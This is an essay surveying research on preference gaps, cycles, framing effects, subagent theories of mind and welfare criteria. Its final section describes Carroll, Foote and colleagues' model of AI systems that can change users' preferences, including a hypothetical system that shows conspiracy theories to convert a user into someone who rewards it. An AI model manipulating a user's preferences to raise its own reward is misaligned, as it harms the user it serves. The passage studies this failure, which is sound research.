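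At least one gap showed up for 39% of people, but gaps showed up in only 2–3% of comparisons. People also seemed to understand the difference between a gap and a tie. When they compared a bet with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and under 1% said they didn't know. They tended to report ties between similar bets and gaps between very different ones. When Nielsen and Rigotti withheld some of the payoffs and made others hard to work out, 76% of a new group reported at least one gap.

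Uncertainty about the word of the day explained few of these gaps. They were nearly as common among people who were sure of the probability (36%) as among those who weren't (43%), and 37% of people still reported a gap when the experimenters told them the exact odds. If these people are committees, most of the disagreement must be about how much risk to take. Cettolin and Riedl's students, by contrast, rarely tossed the coin unless one urn's contents were unknown. The two results are compatible if gaps about risk are narrow, because Nielsen and Rigotti gave each person 50 comparisons, which made a narrow gap easier to detect.

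The same people also compared all the bets without the option of reporting a tie or a gap. In 14% of the cases where they had ranked one bet higher, they now picked the other. If we count each such reversal as a hidden gap, 98% of people had gaps. Nielsen and Rigotti point out that reversals were most common for the pairs on which other people reported gaps, with a correlation of about 0.8.

But a random-utility model also predicts this, because people should make more errors and feel less sure when two bets are close in value. When one bet paid more whatever the word turned out to be, people ranked it higher only 89% of the time, so mistakes could explain many of the reversals. The 39% figure is therefore better evidence of gaps than the 98% figure.

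Forcing people to choose also led to more cycles. They appeared in 4.0% of forced choices, compared with 1.7% of the rankings people gave freely, or 3.3% of those rankings if we include cycles that involve a tie. Gaps and ties only partly explain the extra cycles, since 71% of the cycles under forced choice involved no comparison that the person had called a tie or a gap.

*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) handles ties differently, by letting people pick several items from a menu. Someone who picks everything gets a random item at no cost, while someone who picks only some items and later wants a different one loses money. People therefore have a reason to rule out an item only if they expect to stand by that decision.

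### Do people really prefer in circles?

The classic evidence for cyclic preferences comes from Tversky's 1969 experiment with five gambles.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 |

Tversky showed each gamble's chance of winning as a sector of a disc, and neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. He expected people to ignore such small differences and take the larger prize, choosing a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. The difference in chances between a and e is easy to see, so they might choose e over a and complete a cycle.

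Tversky started with 18 students, selected eight who had shown signs of this pattern, and had them choose between the gambles in each pair 20 times over several weeks. He looked at which gamble each student chose more often in each pair, and concluded that most of the eight had cyclic preferences. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne later corrected the statistical test and found a significant cycle for only one student.

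In 2011, Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober raised a more basic objection. Even a real cycle in someone's majority choices doesn't show that she ever had a cyclic preference. Suppose Ingrid draws one of these rankings at random, with equal chances, each time she chooses:

- x, y, z
- y, z, x
- z, x, y

She picks x over y two thirds of the time, y over z two thirds of the time, and z over x two thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle even though each of her rankings is transitive. Three voters can produce a cycle by majority rule in the same way, but here the votes come from one person on different occasions.

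To test for cyclic preferences, we need a condition that any mixture of transitive rankings must satisfy. Whenever Ingrid ranks x above y and y above z, she also ranks x above z. The probability of the last is therefore at least the probability that the first two hold together, which gives

$$P(x \text{ over } y) + P(y \text{ over } z) - P(x \text{ over } z) \le 1.$$

Ingrid's random rankings satisfy this condition exactly, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. If she instead has a fixed cyclic preference and makes a mistake 10% of the time, the left side becomes 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7. A fixed cycle violates the condition unless she makes mistakes at least a third of the time.

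Regenwetter and colleagues applied conditions like this to Tversky's data and reconsidered more than 20 other studies of supposedly cyclic choices. In many of them, the data were consistent with transitive preferences that vary from one trial to the next. Tversky had picked the students most likely to cycle, so their data should have been among the best places to find a fixed cyclic preference. Without evidence of one, variation is the simpler explanation, because we already need it to explain why people give different answers when asked the same question again.

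However, the test can miss cycles. If the three probabilities were drawn at random, they would satisfy the conditions two thirds of the time, though the test is harder to pass with five gambles. Michael Birnbaum objected that the method uses only averages. Someone who follows one cycle this week and the reverse cycle next week would choose each option in each pair half the time and pass, without ever having transitive preferences. Detecting this requires checking whether the same person repeats a whole pattern of choices within a session. When Birnbaum and Roman Gutierrez looked for repeated cycles with gambles like Tversky's, they found very few.

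May asked each question only once, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the students whose choices formed a cycle have the professor's kind of preferences. For now, there is little evidence that many people do, so the unanimity rule's inability to produce cycles is only a weak objection to it.

### When the question changes the answer

Noise is a poor explanation when people's answers change in a predictable direction. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported experiments with pairs of bets like this one.

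| | Chance of winning | Prize | Otherwise | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 35/36 | $4 | Lose $1 | $3.86 |
| Bigger bet | 11/36 | $16 | Lose $1.50 | $3.85 |

People often chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the bigger one. In one experiment with 173 students, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. 144 never made the opposite reversal, choosing the bigger bet but putting a higher price on the safer one.

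If choosing and pricing both revealed one ranking, each with an error rate of $r$, the two reversals would be equally common. People who prefer the safer bet would choose it but price the bigger one higher with probability $(1-r)r$. People who prefer the bigger bet would show the same reversal with probability $r(1-r)$, by choosing wrongly and pricing correctly. The opposite reversal would also have probability $r(1-r)$ in both groups, so the result doesn't depend on what share of people prefer each bet. Noise could produce the lopsided pattern only if errors were more common in one procedure than in the other.

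Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same effect among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott then set out to discredit it. They suspected that the subjects had too little at stake or expected psychologists to trick them. But the reversals persisted, and paying people for their answers did not reduce them.

In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested whether these people had cyclic preferences. They picked a sure sum between the prices a person had put on the two bets, then asked the person to choose between that sum and each bet. Only about a tenth of the reversals came from cycles. In about two thirds, people had overpriced the bet with the bigger prize, pricing it above the sure sum but then choosing the sure sum over it. People seem to pay more attention to how many dollars they could win when they have to name a price in dollars.

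Wording can have a similar effect. Cailloux and Destercke also review Tversky and Kahneman's experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% of people chose to save 200 for certain over a gamble with the same average result. When they were described in terms of deaths, only 22% chose the equivalent programme, in which 400 people die.

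A committee can fit both results if one subagent cares about the size of the prize and another about the chance of winning, or if one cares about gains and another about losses. But the subagents' weights have to depend on how the experimenter asks the question, so a committee with fixed weights can't fit both. A changing-preference model can fit them by making salience depend on the question, as Dietrich and List do. The results don't favour either model, because both depend on a psychological claim about what a question makes people notice.

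### Arbitrary but orderly prices

Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec found in 2003 that an irrelevant number could affect what people would pay. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price and said whether they would buy each product at that price. Then they stated the most they would pay for each one.

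On average, students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 for a cordless keyboard, and those with numbers in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet over 95% of students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a highly rated wine than for an ordinary one. In another experiment, people named the payment they would want for listening to an unpleasant noise. Those given a higher starting number asked for more, but people still sensibly asked for more when the noise was longer.

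Ariely and colleagues called this coherent arbitrariness. It resembles an agent filling a preference gap at random and keeping to the result. Suppose Ingrid's subagents value a keyboard at $15 and $60. They agree that she should buy it below $15 and not above $60, but disagree about the prices in between. If an arbitrary number leads her to settle on $50, and she then prices other things to match, her later answers will look like those of someone who had a definite preference all along. We can't tell from a single session whether she had a gap or the number changed her preference.

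Replications have made the effect look smaller. Oscar Bergman and colleagues replicated it with social security numbers and consumer goods in Sweden. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only weak effects on prices for goods and lotteries. When Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment, they found a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant. A 2021 meta-analysis by Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides still found a moderate effect on average. An irrelevant number can probably change some people's prices, but the original results are not a reliable estimate of how much.

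### From one week to the next

Jackson and Yariv's subjects chose for other people and never had a chance to abandon a plan. In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) had first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia choose for themselves between a smaller payment and a larger one a week later, then choose again when the earlier payment was due. The students already attended weekly tutorials, so the experimenters could pay them on different dates without requiring extra trips.

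At least half of the students were time-consistent, but about a quarter of these weren't stationary, meaning that delaying both payments equally changed their answer. About half of the students who abandoned their earlier choice were stationary. Since any two of Millner and Heal's three properties imply the third, both groups must have ranked the payments differently on different dates. Present bias alone can't explain this, but a real change in preferences could. Noise could too, because a student who answers somewhat randomly will sometimes appear to change.

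*Revising Commitments* (Giné, Goldberg and colleagues, 2016) gives a reason to think that not all such changes are random. The researchers let people in rural Malawi revise earlier decisions about when to receive money. People shifted more of it towards the present if an earlier survey had found them to be present-biased, or if the researchers had randomly assigned them to revise closer to the first possible payment date. Random errors wouldn't depend on the date in this way.

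### Over years and after shocks

Over longer periods, people's attitudes to risk and delay are fairly stable, though how stable depends on how researchers measure them. Over two years, Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger offered about 1,400 people in Boston choices between earlier and later real payments. The overall pattern of patience was the same in both years, and people who took part twice tended to give similar answers. Some people's answers did change, but this wasn't related to changes in their income or family situation.

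Renato Frey and colleagues gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking and retested some of the participants after six months. People's descriptions of their own willingness to take risks were quite stable, while their behaviour in laboratory tasks was much less so. If their underlying taste for risk had changed, their descriptions should have changed too, so much of the instability in the tasks is probably measurement error.

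A low correlation over time is weak evidence that tastes have changed, because noise in the measurements also lowers it. Suppose people's scores on a test correlate at 0.6 with their scores a day later, and at 0.5 with their scores a year later. If tastes don't change in a day, noise alone explains why the one-day correlation is only 0.6, and the underlying tastes correlate at 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, over the year. Taken alone, the 0.5 would greatly overstate how much tastes change.

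Slow change is easier to detect in averages over many people, because random errors cancel out. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues followed large samples in Germany and the Netherlands and found that people become less willing to take risks as they age, until about 65, when the decline levels off. A committee with fixed utilities and weights can't produce this pattern. A committee in which a cautious subagent gains weight over the decades could, but the modeller would have to explain why the weight changes.

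Shocks can also change attitudes to risk, though not always in the same direction.

| Shock | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| Low stock returns during a person's lifetime (Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel, 2011) | Less willing to take financial risks |
| The 2008 financial crisis, among clients of an Italian bank (Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales, 2018) | More risk-averse, including clients who had lost nothing |
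| Floods and earthquakes in Indonesia (Lisa Cameron and Manisha Shah, 2015) | More risk-averse |
| The 2011 earthquake in Japan (Chie Hanaoka and colleagues, 2018) | Men in harder-hit places more willing to take risks, even five years later |

Some of these people may have changed their beliefs instead of their tastes. Someone who has lived through a crash may expect another, and a villager who has just seen a flood may think the world is more dangerous. Guiso and colleagues therefore showed students a short scene from a horror film, which contained no information about shares, and found that it made them more risk-averse. This suggests that the cause was fear, which is temporary. An effect that lasts five years, like the one in Japan, is harder to attribute to a passing emotion.

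### Noise, change or subagents?

Transitive preferences with noise can explain most apparent cycles, many reversals between repeated choices, and much of the instability in laboratory measures of risk preference. They can't explain the effects of pricing, wording and age, because those effects have a consistent direction. In those cases either the preferences or the subagents' weights must change, which rules out a committee that keeps both fixed.

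No finding strictly requires subagents. The best evidence for them comes from the students in Cettolin and Riedl's experiment who repeatedly let a coin choose between two urns but wouldn't pay for it. Knetsch's students may have become attached to their mugs, and Danan and Ziegelmeyer's subjects may have expected their tastes to change, but Cettolin and Riedl's students owned neither urn and had nothing to gain by waiting. Two or more fixed valuations that disagree over a range of odds explain their behaviour well. We can call those valuations subagents or just say that each student has a preference gap, and both descriptions fit the same choices.

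## Are subagents parts of the mind or only a description of choices?

Wentworth hoped to learn something about minds, as well as choices, from preference gaps. His post *Why Subagents?* (2019) presents the argument as a theoretical grounding for multi-agent models of human cognition. A reader objected that people who say the mind consists of subagents usually mean something more substantial than that its preferences have gaps but no cycles. The reader also worried that such committees might be so easy to find that finding one would not mean much.

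### Wentworth's reply

Wentworth answered that the absence of cycles is a demanding condition, and compared preferences to an electric field. Suppose Ingrid owns amounts $x$ and $y$ of two goods, and an arrow at each point shows which way she would like to move and how strongly. If the arrow is $(y, x)$, it points up the slope of the utility function $xy$, and her gains and losses around any closed loop cancel out. If the arrow is $(-y, x)$, an anticlockwise trip around a square with sides of 1, starting from $(0, 0)$, brings her gains of 0, 1, 1 and 0 on the four sides. By her own reckoning she has gained 2, even though she is back where she started. Most fields contain loops like this.

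But a single utility function produces the well-behaved field in this example. The comparison shows that acyclic preferences are unusual but leaves open whether several parts produce them.

Wentworth also argues from evolution. If a brain consists of subagents, a mutation that alters one of them produces a slightly different committee, whose preferences still have no cycles, so it can't waste resources by trading in circles. In a brain built any other way, most mutations would introduce cycles. Wentworth therefore conjectured that committee-like behaviour rarely evolves in brains that aren't made of subagents.

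But the argument doesn't favour committees over simpler designs. A brain that gives every option one score and picks the highest also has no cycles, no matter how mutations change the scores. A committee is guaranteed to avoid cycles only while it keeps the unanimity rule, and a mutation that replaced vetoes with majority voting could give it the professor's cyclic preferences. Wentworth also came to think that vetoes make a committee miss gains, which natural selection should also select against.

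### Sotala's account

Sotala bases his model on psychology and neuroscience instead of on choices. A subagent is a subsystem that reacts to certain information by pushing for a certain response, and it can be as small as one habit. The subsystems exchange information through what neuroscientists call a global workspace, which contains whatever we are conscious of at the moment. In *Sequence introduction*, Sotala has subagents vote on what enters the workspace next, and treats deliberate reasoning as a chain of their outputs held together by working memory.

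Suppose Ingrid has a habit of checking her phone when she is bored, and wants to let her mind wander instead. Simplified, the conflict goes like this:

1. Boredom enters the workspace and activates the phone habit.
2. The habit sends a bid for reaching for the phone to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select actions. If Ingrid notices what she is about to do, a planning subagent may send a rival bid.
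3. The stronger bid suppresses the weaker one until it controls her movements.
4. If the result is rewarding, similar bids from the same subagent count for more next time.

Some subagents have much more weight than others. Sotala borrows the idea of a protector from Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy. A protector forms after a painful experience and overrides the planning subagent when a similar experience seems likely. In Sotala's example, Eric learns as a child that disagreeing is dangerous, so one protector makes him agree to everything. As an adult he takes on too much, and another protector keeps him away from people who might ask for favours. When this isn't enough, a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for not doing what he promised.

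Each protector behind Eric's seemingly irrational behaviour prevents an outcome that the system treats as worse. Sotala thinks people change a bad habit when the system as a whole is confident enough that the alternative is better, no heavily weighted protector objects, and they have enough slack in their lives to try it. A protector may also relax if the person revisits the memory behind it and finds that the danger has passed.

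In Sotala's model, unlike Wentworth's committee, a strong bid wins despite objections, weights shift with learning and stress, and new protectors join. Sotala also suggests that the brain may track which subsystems predict best in each situation and give their bids more weight. This weighting resembles Critch and Russell's rule, but it is learned and needs no prior agreement.

Because different settings activate different subagents, a person built this way would look more like someone with changing preferences. Evidence for Sotala's subagents would therefore do little to support a committee with fixed utilities and vetoes, and the theorem about such committees is only weak support for Sotala's account.

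### Minsky and shard theory

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described the mind in *The Society of Mind* (1986) as a society of simple agents, none of which has a mind of its own. When a child plays with blocks, for example, an agent called Builder stacks them and one called Wrecker knocks them down. Both belong to a larger agent, Play, which competes with Eat and Sleep for control. If Builder and Wrecker keep obstructing each other, Play loses control and the child goes off to eat. A deadlock between Wentworth's subagents preserves the current state, whereas a deadlock between Minsky's agents passes control to another agent.

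Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory, from 2022, explains where such parts might come from. A shard is a set of learned computations that past rewards have strengthened. It influences decisions mainly in situations similar to those where the rewards occurred. A toddler who has enjoyed juice after grabbing a pouch may at first want juice only when a pouch is in sight. As the child learns more, the same shard can favour longer plans, such as going to the kitchen to look for juice.

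| Model | What a part is | When it has influence | What happens when parts disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth's committee | A fixed utility function | On every choice | The current state stays |
| Sotala's subagents | A subsystem with a learned response | When something in the workspace activates it | The bid with the most weighted support wins |
| Minsky's society | A simple process without a mind | When other agents activate it | A long conflict lets other agents take over |
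| Shard theory | A learned value | In situations like those that formed it | The active shards jointly determine the choice |

### One value system or two?

If people have an impatient subagent and a patient one, brain scans might show two systems. In 2004, Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen looked for them with functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Fourteen people chose between a smaller payment and a larger one that would come at least two weeks after it. The payments ranged from $5 to $40 and were due between the day of the experiment and six weeks later. Each person received one of the payments they chose.

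Several regions, including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one of the payments was available that day. The lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were about equally active whatever the delays. When people could have had money that day but chose to wait, the lateral prefrontal and parietal regions were more active than the first group. McClure and his co-authors concluded that an impatient system, which responds mainly to immediate rewards, competes with a more patient one. *Time Discounting for Primary Rewards* (McClure, Ericson and colleagues, 2007) extended the findings to thirsty people choosing between drinks of juice or water, with delays of minutes.

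However, people also value money available today more than the same money next month, so a single system that tracked value would also be more active when a choice included money today. The 2004 team tried to rule this out by estimating how much each choice was worth and removing the effect of value from the data. But they assumed a constant discount rate of 7.5% a week. If people discounted the first few weeks more steeply, this correction would have been too small.

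In 2007, Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher estimated separately how much each person discounted later payments. Ten people chose between $20 immediately and a larger payment later, with varying amounts and delays. Activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with the value each person placed on the later payment. These were among the regions that the 2004 study had linked to impatience. If they had belonged to a system that responded mainly to immediate rewards, their activity should have fallen faster with delay than the person's own valuations did, but the two fell at the same rate.

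Every choice in that experiment included an immediate payment, so it didn't repeat the comparison McClure's team had made. Kable and Glimcher (2010), in *An "as soon as possible" effect in human intertemporal decision making*, later studied choices in which both payments were delayed. They found that people discount from the soonest payment on offer rather than from today. Suppose Ingrid divides a payment by $1 + 0.01d$, where $d$ is the delay in days.

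| Choice | Discounting from today | Discounting from the soonest payment |
|---|---|---|
| $20 today or $27 in 50 days | 20 against 18: takes the $20 | 20 against 18: takes the $20 |
| $20 in 60 days or $27 in 110 days | 12.5 against 12.9: waits for the $27 | 20 against 18: takes the $20 |

Inner-conflict models, in which an impatient self loses influence when both rewards are far away, predict the switch in the middle column. In *Neuroeconomic Studies of Impulsivity*, Glimcher, Kable and Louie report that ten people, who each made at least 576 choices, departed significantly from these models' predictions. In the scans, activity in the value regions followed the value of both immediate and delayed rewards.

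Later studies mostly favour a shared value signal. *A meta-analysis of neural systems underlying delay discounting* (Lakhani, Souther and colleagues, 2026) combined 80 imaging studies with 3,235 participants. Brain activity didn't reliably differ between impulsive and patient choices in the way that two competing systems would produce. Subjective value reliably engaged the value regions, while hard choices engaged the frontal and parietal regions that McClure's team had linked to patience. That team had also found more activity there when choices were hard, so these regions may respond to the effort of deciding. Kable co-wrote the meta-analysis, but its data come from many laboratories. An earlier meta-analysis, *Charting the brain networks of impulsivity* (2024), found consistent activity for impulsive choices, but this largely overlapped with activity for subjective value. No region was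 consistently active for patient choices.

However, average activity can hide information. *Multivariate analysis differentiates intertemporal choices in both value and cognitive control network* (Ye and Wang, 2023) looked at patterns of activity instead and found that control regions also helped to distinguish between choices. *Multiregional representations of intertemporal decision making in human single neurons* (Gill, Omidbeigi and colleagues, 2025) recorded 193 neurons in nine epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. Before the decision, 96% of the neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, 75% in the amygdala and 68% in the hippocampus showed activity that predicted whether the patient would wait. The information was clearly widespread, although predictions based on a typical neuron were right less than 60% of the time.

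A brain region can also support patience without competing against the value system. *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification* (2020) describes a brain-stimulation experiment on this junction, which seems to help people wait by focusing their attention on their own future. The junction's interaction with the striatum modulated value signals in the striatum.

Even a decisive result would not settle whether subagents are parts of the mind. Two systems could be two stages of one calculation, and a single value signal could be the sum of many subagents' bids. *Arbitration between controlled and impulsive choices* (2015) describes evidence that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex combines how tasty a food is with how healthy it is. This might be a taste subagent and a health subagent reaching a compromise, or one evaluator using two criteria.

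### Conflict without agents

One sceptic on LessWrong argues that agency is an unnecessary hypothesis. The brain can prepare several actions at once and has to stop all but one, so competing motor programmes are enough to explain why people fail to do what they intended. Sotala's account of the phone habit would work just as well if we replaced "subagent" with "habit". The sceptic also worries that someone who blames a part of themselves for browsing the internet can avoid admitting that they want to browse. People can learn to experience their minds in the terms a therapist gives them, so their reports of talking to their parts are weak evidence that the parts existed beforehand.

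Automatic habits don't explain every inner conflict, though. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* (Wang and Monterosso, 2025) compares two drivers. One is heading for her old workplace by mistake and turns round as soon as she notices. The other is trying to quit smoking but is on her way to buy cigarettes, and she keeps going even though she knows where she is headed. Small daily payments for not smoking help people abstain, so smoking responds to its consequences in a way that a purely automatic response wouldn't. This still doesn't require a smoking subagent, because a person with a single evaluator that gives too much weight to immediate pleasure would also keep driving, and might also abstain if paid.

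### What would show that the parts are real?

Sotala didn't know how to test whether apparent subagents are separate or come from one process working with contradictory beliefs and goals. One kind of evidence that they are separate would be that they learn separately. Wang and Monterosso describe how researchers test for this in rats that have learned to press a lever for sunflower seeds. The researchers give a rat seeds together with an injection that causes nausea, which makes the seeds repulsive. A rat with little training then stops pressing the lever, but a rat with long training keeps pressing for food it no longer wants, so the system that controls the habit hasn't been updated with what another system has learned.

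The two systems also use different kinds of memory. People with amnesia can form habits normally even though they can't remember practising. This is good evidence for separate parts, but such a habit doesn't rank outcomes, so it isn't a subagent with preferences. Better evidence for subagents would be two systems that both plan flexibly towards goals but don't share what they know. Suppose Ingrid learns at work that the cheaper health plan has raised its price. If, at her sister's, she kept making sensible new plans based on the old price, and corrected them only when back at work, two separate planners would be a reasonable explanation.

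Dissociative identity disorder, in which a person seems to have several identities, is weaker evidence that subagents are parts of the mind than it might appear. Sotala places it at the far end of a continuum that starts with everyday procrastination, and attributes the whole range to memories that the brain has failed to integrate. But when Rafaële Huntjens and colleagues tested patients who reported that one identity couldn't remember what another had learned, they found that the information had carried over. The patients may sincerely experience their memories as separate, but that doesn't establish that the memories are separate.

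Bargaining between subagents would be stronger evidence that they are agents. Another critic of subagents points out that someone torn between saving people and not killing anyone in a trolley problem doesn't compromise by pushing the lever one way for a while and then the other. People do promise themselves a treat for finishing a chore, but a single planner could do that to make the chore worth starting.

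Stronger evidence that subagents are parts of the mind would be a want that exaggerates its strength when exaggeration is rewarded, as Ngo feared subagents might. Experimenters could keep a snack and a person's hunger the same, and vary only whether reporting a stronger craving would change what the person gets. The craving might grow just because the person focuses on it more when it matters, so they would also need a condition in which overstating it means fewer snacks later. If physical signs of craving rose when exaggeration was rewarded and fell when it was penalized, without the person intending it, habit would be a poor explanation.

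## How can someone else act on divided or changing preferences?

People who choose on Ingrid's behalf have to do so before anyone knows whether her subagents are parts of her mind. Suppose her employer must enrol her in a health plan while she is away, and knows only that she picks the cheaper plan when she is at work and the one with wider cover when she is at her sister's.

One approach is to act only on the choices that don't conflict. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) count option x as better than y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the other options or the frame. A frame is a feature of the situation that may affect her choice but isn't part of what she gets, such as where she is or how someone presents the options.

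| Plans on offer | Choice at work | Choice at her sister's | What the employer can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and old | Cheap | Cheap | Cheap is better than old |
| Wide and old | Wide | Wide | Wide is better than old |
| Cheap and wide | Cheap | Wide | Nothing |
| All three | Cheap | Wide | Only that old is not the best |

This works like a committee with one subagent for each place. Bernheim and Rangel prove that x is better than y under the criterion exactly when all these subagents strictly prefer x to y, provided that every menu can occur in every frame and her choices within each frame maximise a utility function. A slightly weaker version, which allows some subagents to be indifferent, matches the unanimity rule. The employer can use the criterion without believing in subagents, because it refers only to choices.

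The criterion also handles people whom no such committee can represent, such as the professor with cyclic preferences. Suppose she picks the full post when offered all three. The criterion then ranks the full post above the associate post and the associate post above the assistant post. It doesn't rank the assistant post against the full post, because she has chosen each when the other was available. The criterion's ranking can't contain a cycle as long as she picks something from every menu. If each of three options ranked below another of the three, she could never choose any of them from the menu of all three.

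If a helper counts one of Ingrid's choices as a guide to her welfare, Bernheim and Rangel's criterion never implies that she could have chosen something better. Any other criterion with this property ranks fewer pairs of options. To recommend one of the two main health plans, the helper therefore has to disregard some of Ingrid's choices.

### Which choices should count?

We could remove the conflict by adding more detail to the options, as we did with the cities Ingrid had travelled from. But this can leave a helper unable to use her preferences as a guide. If the options are "saving, chosen by Ingrid in January" and "spending, chosen by Ingrid in March", the helper can't provide either, because the helper is now choosing. Bernheim and Rangel therefore suggest including a condition in the option only if it stays the same when someone else decides, which is true of a car's colour but not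 of the date on which Ingrid makes up her mind.

Ingrid's January choice to save therefore conflicts with her March choice to spend, and the criterion doesn't rank one above the other. The helper can't settle the matter by asking Ingrid which choice should count. If she answers in January, she is away from temptation, and the dispute is about whether choices made away from temptation deserve more weight.

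Conflicts over time don't always prevent a conclusion, however. For a person with quasi-hyperbolic preferences who correctly predicts her own choices, Bernheim and Rangel prove that a plan $c$ is better than a plan $c'$ exactly when

$$\sum_{k \ge 0} (\beta\delta)^k u(c_k) > u(c'_0) + \beta \sum_{k \ge 1} \delta^k u(c'_k).$$

The right side is how much she values $c'$ at the start. The left side discounts $c$ more heavily, as if she applied her present bias again in every period. We can apply this to the three films from earlier, with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\delta = 1$.

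| Film | Value on the left side | Value on the right side |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, today | 6 | 6 |
| Good, next week | 5 | 5 |
| Great, in two weeks | 4 | 8 |

The acceptable film is better than the good one, since 6 is greater than 5. The criterion doesn't rank the great film against either of them, because whether Ingrid chooses it depends on whether she can commit herself. If the helper counts only choices that she makes all at once and can't revise, the great film beats the acceptable one and is the only film that no other beats. Counting only these choices favours Ingrid's view today, since she can't choose next week to have seen a film today.

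Bernheim and Rangel would also exclude choices in which the person misunderstood her options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look only to the left, which doesn't show that they want to be hit. If Ingrid misread the price of the wide plan at her sister's, her employer can ignore that choice and enrol her in the cheap plan. Her choices alone can't identify her mistakes, so her employer needs other evidence, such as a test of what she knew. But if she understood both leaflets and still changed her mind, this method gives no reason to exclude either choice.

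### Does unanimity decide enough?

A government that serves many people has even less guidance. Suppose Ingrid values an extra day off at anything from $100 to $300, depending on the frame, and her sister at anything from $200 to $400. If Ingrid sells a day to her sister, she needs more than $300 to be better off in every frame, but her sister can't pay more than $200 without being worse off in some frame. If her sister sells, she needs more than $400, and Ingrid can't pay more than $100. So neither trade is a clear improvement, and the same is true if they start with slightly more or less money or time off.

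In *Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics*, Mandler (2016) argues that criteria like Bernheim and Rangel's therefore leave too many choices undecided. When people's ranges overlap like this, all the nearby ways of dividing the goods are also Pareto-optimal. If a factory starts to pollute slightly, the result can still be Pareto-optimal, so these criteria give the government no grounds to intervene.

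Mandler's remedy is to add up people's utilities separately for each group of goods. Suppose a planner has ten days off and $1,000 to divide between the sisters. The planner judges that $x$ days are worth $2\sqrt{x}$ to Ingrid and $\sqrt{x}$ to her sister, and that money benefits them equally, also with diminishing returns. The total benefit from the days is largest if Ingrid gets eight and her sister two, and the total benefit from the money is largest if they split it equally. Ingrid may weigh time against money differently at work and at home, but this doesn't affect the best way to divide the days or the money.

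Mandler proves that there is always a single best division if the benefit of each group of goods doesn't depend on the others and has strictly diminishing returns. If the benefits depend on each other, there may be many best divisions, though still far fewer than with unanimity. The planner's division can also leave people wanting to trade. If Ingrid cares much more about time off than her sister does in every frame, both might gain if Ingrid traded some of her money for some of her sister's days off. Such conflicts disappear when people's preferences have wide enough gaps, because then no trade makes both better off in every frame.

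The remedy doesn't help Ingrid's employer, though. It determines how to share out days and dollars between people, but not how many dollars one person should give up for a day or wider cover. To decide that, the employer needs a way to weigh one of Ingrid's frames against another.

Danan shows how hard it is to fill such gaps with a general rule. Suppose the rule must rank every pair of options, satisfy independence over lotteries, compare two options using only the utilities that the person's subagents give them, and treat options as equal if all the subagents do. If the subagents range from preferring x by five points to preferring y by five points, swapping x and y leaves the range unchanged, so the rule must rank them equally. Danan's conditions also imply that a tie must remain a tie when the range narrows. The rule would therefore have to rank x and y equally even if all the subagents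 preferred x by one or two points, and would end up ranking all options equally.

A helper can avoid this result by leaving some options unranked or by giving up independence. Danan also describes a way to combine the two: follow the subagents when they agree, and otherwise choose the option whose lowest score is highest. Suppose the cheap plan scores 8 at work and 3 at Ingrid's sister's, and the wide plan scores 5 and 9. The employer would choose the wide plan, because its lowest score is 5 rather than 3. But a coin toss between the plans has expected scores of 6.5 and 6, so the employer would prefer the toss to either plan, as the committee choosing between the sea and the mountains did. The scores also have to be on a common scale, which can't be worked out from Ingrid's choices.

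### When the helper can change the person

Ingrid's employer only has to interpret her choices. A helper who deals with her every day may also change what she wants, and could then satisfy her by making her easier to please. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this problem for AI systems. Their model has a set of outside situations $s$, a set of mental states $\theta$, and a set of actions $a$ that the system can take. A transition rule

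$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

gives the probability of each new situation and mental state. A reward function $R_\theta$ describes how the person in state $\theta$ judges what happens, including things that happen while she is in another state.

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it stops, he goes back to normal. In his normal state, he values a day without conspiracy theories at 10 and a day with them at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he values a day without them at −100 and a day with them at 100. Suppose he starts in his normal state and uses the system for three days.

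| Whose judgement counts | Never show them | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he is each day | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

A system that serves the original Bob leaves him alone. One that serves the present Bob accepts a loss of 100 on the first day, because it can turn him into someone who enjoys the next two. Over two days this wouldn't be worth it, since the total would be 0 instead of 20. A system that serves the final Bob would convert him even if it had only one day, because it no longer counts the original Bob's objections.

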